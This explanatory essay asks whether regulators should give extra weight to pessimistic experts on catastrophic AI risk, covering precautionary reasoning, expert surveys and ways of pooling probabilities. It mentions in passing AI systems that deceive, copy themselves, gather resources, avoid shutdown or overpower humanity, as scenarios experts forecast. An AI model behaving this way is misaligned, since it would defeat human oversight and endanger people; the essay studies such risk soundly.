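# Giving extra weight to pessimistic experts on catastrophic AI risk

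## What the argument claims

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) give estimates that differ by factors of hundreds for how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or death on a very large scale. No track record shows who is right. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that decision-makers should therefore give extra weight to the most worried experts, because ignoring a true warning would do far more harm than heeding a false one. The idea predates worry about AI and is related to the precautionary principle, under which authorities may restrict an activity before science has established that it does harm.

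Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may go ahead with a new and much more capable AI system. Of two experts she respects equally, one puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 50%. Both figures resemble published estimates. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, while a group of concerned participants put it at 25%. The regulator has to say yes or no without being able to find out first which expert is right, and waiting is a "no" for as long as it lasts.

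The case for leaning toward the expert who said 50% has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody understands the technology well.
2. Credible experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe.
3. A missed warning costs far more than a false alarm.
4. Nobody can undo the harm once it has happened.
5. So the pessimists deserve extra weight.

Here, "pessimist" means an expert whose risk estimate is high compared with those of other experts, and "optimist" means one whose estimate is low, regardless of temperament.

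The premises about poor understanding and disagreement have good support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and learn something about one another's answers between rounds. Its 272 participants disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed more about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend), which has no comparable record, than about cybercrime, where precedents can partly anchor an estimate. The premise about the harm from each kind of error is harder to assess than it looks. Extinction is obviously worse than a false alarm, but the harm from a false alarm depends on how the regulator responds, and a month's inspection does much less harm than a permanent ban.

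The four premises also do not imply that pessimists are right more often than optimists. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "extra weight" means, and people who make the argument mean at least three different things by it.

### Belief, decision and burden of proof

Under the belief version, the regulator should move her own probability of catastrophe toward the pessimist's. Under the decision version, she can keep her probability but should act more cautiously than it alone would suggest. Under the burden-of-proof version, someone must investigate a credible warning before anyone dismisses it, and those who want to dismiss it must show that it is wrong.

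A person can accept one of these versions and reject the others. Suppose an official puts the chance that a dam will fail this year at 1 in 10,000, and an outside engineer puts it at 1 in 20. The official finds the engineer's model crude, keeps her own figure, and does not evacuate the valley. But she sends a crew to inspect the dam before she sets the warning aside. She has accepted only the burden-of-proof version. A colleague who shares her figure but lowers the reservoir as a precaution has accepted the decision version without the belief version.

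The mathematician Timothy Gowers, for example, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) why he agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He felt less concerned than its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, but joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be and, with stakes this high, wanted as many people as possible thinking seriously about the question.

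The precautionary principle is ambiguous in the same way. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* lists three readings of it: a rule for choosing actions, a rule for forming beliefs, and a requirement on policymakers' procedures. The best-known formulations concern action. The Wingspread Statement, for instance, calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reading to AI and international law. It classes the existential threat from AI as a risk whose existence scientists dispute, and concludes that such a risk could in theory require precautionary regulation.

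The belief reading also has defenders, though they often defend something milder than extra weight for pessimists. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, recounts that the philosopher Martin Peterson had an impossibility result against every version of the precautionary principle as a rule of action where outcomes may be fatal. Peterson therefore recast the principle as guidance on what to believe. Part of that guidance is that an appraisal should consider all expert views, including those of less prominent experts. This means considering a worried minority's views, but not giving them extra weight.

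On a strict view, high stakes should have no bearing on belief, because the size of a loss is no evidence that the loss will happen. Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, explores a middle position, in which higher stakes raise the amount of evidence a person needs in order to know something without changing how confident they are. The paper uses an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose. A man drives past his bank on a Friday, sees long queues, and remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on whether he gets to the bank before Monday, he says he knows it will be open tomorrow and drives home. If a large cheque will bounce unless he pays in his wages before Monday, he is just as confident that the bank will be open, but he admits that he does not know and goes in to check.

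In the case of AI, the example supports the burden-of-proof version more than the belief version. The belief "this system is safe" would be disastrous if false, so it needs the most evidence. But this doesn't give the regulator a reason to raise her estimate of the risk from, say, 5% to 20%.

An early and influential statement of the whole argument, the philosopher Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984), mixes the versions. Jonas argued that because the stakes are so large and prediction is so weak, we should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). He called this rule pragmatic, which suggests that it is about action. But *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* classes it as precaution about how to perceive risks, and takes it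 to give pessimistic predictions more weight without letting them overrule everything else. Bertrand Guillaume's *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019) reads Jonas more radically, as holding that the mere possibility of the worst case is enough and that the uncertainty never goes away. The precautionary principle, by contrast, comes with provisional measures that authorities adjust as knowledge grows. On Guillaume's reading, the regulator may never lift a hold that she would expect to review under the precautionary principle.

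### Probability without a track record

An expert's probability of catastrophe is a degree of belief, not a frequency calculated from past cases. It measures how strongly the expert expects catastrophe, on a scale from 0 (certain it will not happen) to 1 (certain it will). An expert who says "50%" thinks catastrophe is about as likely as heads on a fair coin. The number doesn't show how much evidence the belief rests on, which can be a great deal or almost none.

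The classic distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, as an insurer does with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. A first encounter with machines more capable than people is uncertain in this sense. Knight also said, though his modern readers tend to skip this, that the distinction makes no difference to conduct when only a single instance is at issue. In such cases, he wrote, the person deciding turns an opinion into a rough probability and treats it like any other, and the regulator may end up doing the same.

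Policy analysts now use the term "deep uncertainty", which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The two experts in the regulator's office disagree about the probabilities, which is enough to meet this definition.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to distinguish randomness from ignorance. An observer has seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. The question is how likely the next roll is to show a star.

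- Only one side certainly has a star, so the evidence justifies a confidence of 1/6.
- One in three of the sides seen so far has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.
- Up to four sides could have stars, so a star is plausible to the degree 4/6.

The roll is random, but uncertainty about the unseen faces comes from ignorance, which the observer could remedy by turning the die over. Lohn thinks uncertainty about existential risk from AI is mostly of this second kind.

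Lohn writes an expert's position as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will come (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The stated probability is C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. For the die, C is 1/6 and N is 2/6, which gives 1/3. Suppose the sceptics hold C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the concerned group holds C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. The sceptics' stated probability is then 0.1% and the concerned group's is 25%, which is 250 times as high, although both groups see equally strong evidence for catastrophe. They differ over the evidence against it and over how much they think they know.

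Lohn made up these triplets to show what is possible; the groups never answered the extra question that would reveal their real ones. If a pessimist's position did look like that, it would add little support to the belief version, because the pessimist would have no more evidence of danger than the optimist. It would add a lot of support to the burden-of-proof version, because the pessimist would find the case for safety missing.

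A summary of expert opinion can give the median or the mean. The median is the middle estimate when all of them are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five experts say 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%, the median is 2% and the mean is 12.6%. If the most worried expert moves from 50% to 90%, the mean rises to 20.6% and the median stays at 2%. With only two experts, the median and mean are the same. In the regulator's case both are about 25%, which doesn't show how far apart the experts were. Elkin objects to averaging in general for this reason, and would have the decision-maker keep both experts' estimates.

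### "Big bang, low bar"

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price gives the clearest statement of the burden-of-proof version in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2024). He defends the principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks most people would agree on reflection, but that they forget the principle in public debate because it lacks a slogan as handy as "correlation is not causation", which his title is meant to supply.

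Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price begins by contrasting an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is much worse. Courts let some guilty people go, because they most want to avoid convicting the innocent. In both places people guard against the worse error, and in court this is also why the prosecution carries the burden of proof. Price applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that wrongly setting aside a warning of extinction is the worst possible error, so the burden of proof falls on those who would set it aside.

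Price criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, in which the editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He objects that the editors dismissed the concern without the expertise, or anything like the certainty, that dismissal would require. He does not say that the doomsday is likely, and he grants that there are major figures on both sides. He extends the objection to sceptics who are experts in AI, asking whether they have estimated the chance that they are wrong and whether that chance is low enough for a risk of this size.

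Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and calls this rate a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that threatens the species. Even the 0.1% estimate from the optimist in the regulator's office is 10,000 times higher than that limit. So on Price's principle, the regulator should investigate the risk no matter which expert she believes, and she doesn't need to give the pessimist extra weight to reach that conclusion.

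That is a strength of the burden-of-proof version, but it also reveals a problem, because nobody can show that a new technology carries a risk below one in 10 million when there are no cases to count. If dismissing a warning requires proving safety to that standard, nobody will ever dismiss one, and a demand for inquiry becomes a permanent veto. Price himself recommends something much more modest, which is that a broad community of experts work on short-term and long-term risks together. His principle supports investigating a warning carefully before dismissing it, but doesn't settle what to do if the experts still disagree afterwards.

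Price answers two objections. The first is that there are no objective probabilities for AI disaster. He replies that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and that people who cannot avoid a choice must work with rough and contested estimates. The second is that enormous stakes would make any far-fetched threat decisive, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny.

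Other critics question the evidence behind the warnings. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* holds that estimates of the risk may be guesses, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that experts on catastrophe may be too pessimistic because worried people choose to study it. Others object to giving the warnings extra weight, because caution can forfeit large benefits or let less careful developers take the lead, and because a rule that always favoured the worst forecast would forbid almost everything.

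## What experts estimate and how far apart they are

Published estimates of the risk are hard to compare because researchers have asked different groups about different events over different periods. Some surveys define a catastrophe as humanity dying out or permanently losing control, while one sets the threshold at a loss of $100 billion. The regulator's two experts could therefore differ partly because they are answering different questions.

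### Surveys from late 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. A catastrophe here was an AI-related disaster that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panellists gave one set of answers for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which it by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

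| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts can accept the same figures for 2100, and agree that progress will be either rapid or slow, but still reach different overall estimates of the risk. If one gives rapid progress a 25% chance and the other gives it 75%, their estimates will be 4% and 8%. They agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and disagree only about how fast it will arrive.

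An earlier LEAP result gives a figure of 23% for rapid progress. Panellists were predicting what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best, so the figure can't be used as the probability that the scenario will come true. The institute first reported it as a probability, but corrected the wording after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected.

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%.

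The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* produced far higher figures for catastrophe within five years. Between September and November 2025, its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming governments and companies carried on as before, the experts gave the catastrophic level an average of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons development. Assuming practical and cost-effective precautions instead, the average for the catastrophic level was still above 10% for five risks.

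The Delphi panel gave a single kind of risk a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, while the median LEAP expert gave AI as a whole 1% at most. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two studies defined catastrophe. The Delphi study counted a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Its financial threshold is the same as the one for LEAP's smaller event. LEAP's experts gave that event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying that by the 62% chance they gave of it happening at all yields roughly 15%, well within the range of the Delphi figures. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few high answers can pull up, while LEAP's are medians.

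The highest survey figures come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

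Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is unlikely to make a career of preventing it, so the lack of low estimates is unsurprising. The spread among the high estimates is more informative, since the highest was 19 times the lowest even in a group that had largely agreed to take the danger seriously.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% may want a slowdown because the stakes are so high, and one who puts it at 20% may oppose a slowdown because less careful developers would take the lead.

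### What laboratory researchers said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. In posts that appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers put things more mildly in the press than in private. Other researchers have made their own views public:

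- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He also called the risk from present models low, as the news site Common Dreams reports, so his figure concerns systems that do not exist yet.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to extinction, and called that "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
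- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, on the condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets this beside the 50% from Irving, who attached no date to it.
- Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, gave no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

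These figures differ more than they seem to because they cover different periods. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year, and 70% over three years would be about 33% a year. Williams's figure is also conditional on nobody intervening, whereas an unconditional estimate includes the chance that somebody does.

The statements show that some senior staff hold high estimates, but not how many do. Nobody sampled the staff, and a laboratory researcher who put the risk at 0.1% had little reason to post about it that week. High estimates were also not new. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

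People also disagree about the experts' motives. Some thought Hubinger's post was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, while Coxon suggests that people inside companies face pressure to sound less worried.

### The 2023 survey and the shape of opinion

The largest set of extinction estimates dates from October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each received one of three slightly different questions at random. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

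| Question | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Press reports and policy papers give this survey's mean as either 16.2% or 14.4%. Both are right, since 16.2% is the mean for the question without a time limit and 14.4% is the mean for the question about the next 100 years. A lower figure for the shorter period makes sense, but different people answered the two questions, and a difference of 1.8 points between groups of this size could easily be chance.

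The median answer to the second question was twice as high, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end humanity and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. A plausible explanation is that naming a specific cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

For the first question, the mean of 16.2% is more than three times the median of 5%. This happens when most answers are low and a minority are very high. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. From these numbers it is possible to work out who holds the risk, in the sense of whose answers make up the mean:

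- The lower half of respondents all answered 5% or less, so together they contribute at most 2.5 of the 16.2 points.
- The upper half therefore contribute at least 13.7 points, or about 85%.
- The most worried twentieth all answered 70% or more, so they alone contribute at least 3.5 points, which is more than the entire lower half.

Most AI researchers put the risk below their average estimate of 16%, while a small group puts it much higher. An official who sees only the average might assume that most researchers believe something close to it. Choosing which kind of average to report means deciding how much the small group should influence the summary.

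Researchers who give high estimates of disaster often have high hopes too. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Grace and colleagues also asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Participants could not choose stopping, so the majority in Sandle's report doesn't by itself prove that opinion has shifted.

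Forecasters in a 2022 tournament gave lower estimates for a narrower event, literal extinction caused by AI by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, a roughly eightfold difference. There were few AI experts, however, and the 95% confidence interval for their median runs from 0.49% to 10%. The superforecasters' interval runs from 0.10% to 0.75%, so the two overlap slightly.

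Together with LEAP's results from 2026, this suggests where the superforecasters disagree with the experts. The superforecasters were, if anything, more confident than the experts that AI would kill dozens of people or cost $100 billion by 2050, but they seem to doubt that such harm would grow into human extinction. These results don't show whether the superforecasters' record on short-term questions makes them better judges of that risk.

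Language models' estimates vary far less than the researchers'. In November 2026, Kauk put the first of the 2023 questions to 241 models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably echoing what people have written, so their answers would give a decision-maker hardly any independent evidence.

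### Wording, format and who replies

About 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted for the 2023 survey took part, and critics suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned the future of AI progress, not its risks, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence comes from participants who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are very unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, and their median was also 5%.

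This supports the median better than the mean. If people who would answer 70% or more were twice as likely as everyone else to take part, correcting for that would hardly change the median but would lower the mean from 16.2% to between 14% and 15%. The Delphi study is more exposed to this problem. Of the 826 people whose invitations its organisers could track, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. The organisers acknowledge that these volunteers may be more concerned than experts in general.

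The format of the answer also matters. Nearly all participants in the 2023 survey were also asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 points among five long-run outcomes. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The mean for this outcome was only 9%, even though the category is at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment and the assumption should, if anything, have raised the figure. People seem to give the worst outcome fewer points when they also have to consider good and neutral ones.

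In research connected with the 2022 tournament, researchers showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of the chance of extinction were lower by a factor of nearly a million, compared with the factor of 500 between the regulator's two experts. If the same effect applied to AI experts, a figure such as 5% might mean little more than "unlikely".

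AI Impacts gives reasons to doubt that the estimates are inflated. Someone who really meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and half of the researchers wrote 5% or more. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers than the rest, though one would expect more thought to lower an inflated estimate. These points support the view that the median researcher sees a real risk, but they cannot show that the right number is 5% rather than, say, 1%.

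Some critics object to asking for probabilities at all, because a single number conveys little about how unsure researchers are or what else about AI worries them. Grace accepts that the individual forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. She argues that they still make a case for serious investigation, because they refute the earlier assumption that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction. That is a good argument for the burden-of-proof version of giving pessimists extra weight, but it supports the belief version much less, because that version depends on the numbers being roughly right.

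### Why debate did not close the gap

If the experts differed only because they had not heard each other's arguments, the regulator could resolve the disagreement by having them talk. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried something like this in spring 2023, in the study from which Lohn takes the figures of 25% and 0.1%. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together eleven experts in the field who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

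The organisers had picked the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not measure the spread in the whole profession. But the exercise was a good test of whether discussion reduces disagreement, and discussion had very little effect. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the concerned group's median more than 160 times the sceptics'.

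Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the disagreement came from misunderstanding or lack of effort. They also asked the participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

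The two groups' expectations for the next few years differed too little to explain the gap. They disagreed more about what happens later, and about how to reason when nothing similar has happened before. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and wanted strong evidence for an extraordinary claim. The concerned group thought that building something more capable than people was itself a strong reason to expect trouble.

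The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a longer period and a broader range of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon things could go wrong and how severe the harm could be. A regulator who has to decide this year cannot count on further debate or evidence from the next few years to settle it.

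## How the method of averaging decides the pessimists' influence

A regulator who cannot tell which expert is right may pool their estimates, or combine them into a single number. The formula she picks can affect that number more than deliberately favouring the pessimists would.

Suppose she consults three experts, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 50%. She has three common formulas to choose from:

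- The median is 1%.
- The linear pool is the ordinary average, P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, where each p is an expert's probability and each w is that expert's weight. The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, P is (0.1% + 1% + 50%)/3, or about 17%.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p). The experts' odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. The pooled odds are O = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃)^(1/3), or about 1 to 46, and P = O/(1 + O) converts them back to a probability of about 2.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.

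The expert who said 50% accounts for 98% of the linear pool. Without that expert, the pool would be 0.55%. So a pessimist can dominate the result even when the regulator weights everyone equally and adopts no precautionary rule. To get 2.1% from a linear pool, the regulator would have to cut the pessimist's weight from a third to about 3%.

Anyone who wants to give pessimists extra weight therefore has to say which averaging method they are starting from. If the regulator counts the pessimist twice, the linear pool rises from 17% to 25% and the geometric mean of odds rises from 2.1% to 5.3%. With equal weights, switching from the geometric mean of odds to the linear pool multiplies the estimate by about eight.

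The formulas also react differently when an expert takes a more extreme view:

| Experts' estimates | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 1% | 2.1% | 17.0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 1% | 4.3% | 30.4% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 50% | 1% | 0.2% | 17.0% |

In the last row, the optimist's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, which hardly changes the linear pool but cuts the geometric mean of odds by a factor of ten. If the optimist said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero too, however worried everyone else was. Whoever names the largest probability has most of the influence on the linear pool, while a very confident optimist can cancel out a pessimist in the geometric mean of odds.

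### When each pool is right

The right formula depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose first that exactly one of them has the correct model of the world, and the regulator has no idea which. Imagine 3,000 decisions like hers, with each expert right in 1,000 of them. Catastrophe follows in 1 of the decisions where the optimist is right, 10 where the middle expert is right and 500 where the pessimist is right. The total is 511 catastrophes, or 17% of the decisions, which is the probability the linear pool gives. The geometric mean of odds would have led her to expect about 64. She should therefore use the linear pool to calculate expected loss, which is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss.

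*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a milder case, in which someone who knows nothing about the subject asks two experts and cannot tell which to trust. One expert says 1% and the other says 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

Suppose instead that the experts have all studied the same evidence and each has misread it a little. Say a perfect reading would give 1%, but one expert overestimates the odds tenfold and another underestimates them tenfold. Their estimates are then 9.2% and 0.1%. The linear pool gives 4.6%, which is far too high, because the first error adds about eight percentage points while the second subtracts less than one. The two errors are equal and opposite in log odds, so they cancel and the geometric mean of odds gives exactly 1%.

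The geometric mean of odds has another attraction, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. It gives the same answer whether the experts update on new evidence before the regulator pools their estimates or she updates the pooled estimate afterwards. Suppose a safety test goes badly, and all three of the original experts agree that this result is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Each should then double their odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.1% in either order, while the linear pool gives 23% if the experts update first and 29% if the regulator updates the pooled figure.

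This is less of a defect than it seems. If the experts represent rival models, the bad test result is also evidence for the pessimist's model, because the pessimist thought such a result more likely than the others did. The pessimist's weight should therefore go up too, and 29% is the correct answer. Averaging the updated estimates with the old weights would be a mistake.

The geometric mean of odds has a slightly better forecasting record than the linear pool. On 847 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.130, against 0.138 for the linear pool. But no settled question can be about human extinction, and when an event does not happen, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get almost the same Brier score. The record therefore doesn't show which formula works best for very small probabilities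 of very large losses.

Disagreement about AI partly fits both patterns. The participants in Rosenberg's adversarial collaboration look more like they hold rival models, since discussion would probably have narrowed the gap further if they had merely misread shared evidence. But an expert who says 50% has usually allowed for the possibility that the optimists are right, so the figure doesn't reflect one model alone.

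A regulator who is unsure which pattern applies can average the estimates from both, weighted by how likely she thinks each pattern is. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the experts hold rival models and a 90% chance that they interpret the same evidence with random error, her estimate should be about 3.6%. At even odds, it should be about 10%. Both figures are well above the median.

### Low risk in most worlds, higher risk on average

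The same choice of average matters when people break the risk into steps. A 2022 simulation used answers from 42 people recruited on online forums where people regularly discuss AI risk. Each respondent gave a probability for each of six steps toward a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, such as whether the system would be hard to align and whether it could gain enough power to overcome humanity. For each of 5,000 possible worlds, the simulation drew a respondent's answer at random separately for each step, then multiplied the six probabilities together.

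About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and the geometric mean of odds across all of them was 1.6%, which the simulation's creator took as the best estimate. These figures are low because a single low answer is enough to make the product small. If four steps each have a 60% chance and a fifth has a 10% chance, the product is about 1.3%. High answers on other steps cannot make up for a low one, because no step can be more than 100% likely.

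The simulation shows how much a central estimate can leave out, but it doesn't show that a regulator should act as if the risk were 1.6%. About 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of 50% or more, and these pulled the ordinary average up to 9.6%. The regulator will live in only one world and can't tell in advance which it is, so if the simulation describes her uncertainty correctly, her chance of catastrophe is 9.6%. The spread matters instead for deciding how much to spend on finding out what kind of world she is in.

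Drawing each step from a different person also lowers the figure. If an optimist gives each of four steps a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each 90%, their overall estimates are 0.01% and 66%, which average 33%. Shuffling their answers between steps lowers the average to 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Shuffling makes sense only if a person's errors on different steps are unrelated, but someone who is too gloomy about whether AI can be aligned may well be too gloomy about whether people could stop it. In the survey, the ordinary average was 17.3% when each respondent's six answers stayed together. Shuffling cut that by almost half because it split up the pessimists' answers.

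### Belief and Plausibility

All of these formulas need only one probability from each expert. Lohn would have the regulator also ask for each expert's certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). In this approach, called Dempster–Shafer theory, "Belief" in a catastrophe is C, the strength of the evidence for it. "Plausibility" is C + I, which is what remains after subtracting N, the strength of the evidence against it.

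Lohn works through an example with two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that catastrophe will come. An analyst has to decide what the other 85% and 80% mean. They could be pure ignorance, or certainty that there will be no catastrophe. In a third version the analyst takes them as certainty but considers each expert only 30% reliable, and so counts 70% of each position as ignorance. The analyst then combines the two positions by one of two rules:

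| What the remainder means | Belief (Dempster) | Plausibility (Dempster) | Belief (Yager) | Plausibility (Yager) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty, with 30% reliability | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The second row shows how the rules differ. The experts' agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's certainty contradicts the other's. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst removes the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. Under Yager's rule, the analyst treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 but Plausibility rises to 0.32.

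The two experts in the first row do not conflict, because neither has evidence against catastrophe. Each has some separate evidence for it, so their combined Belief is higher than either had alone.

The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds would both give between 17% and 18% here, since the experts nearly agree. Lohn's Beliefs run from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant by the rest of their confidence. This range supports Lohn's advice to ask them what they meant, and shows how much an analyst could change the result by guessing.

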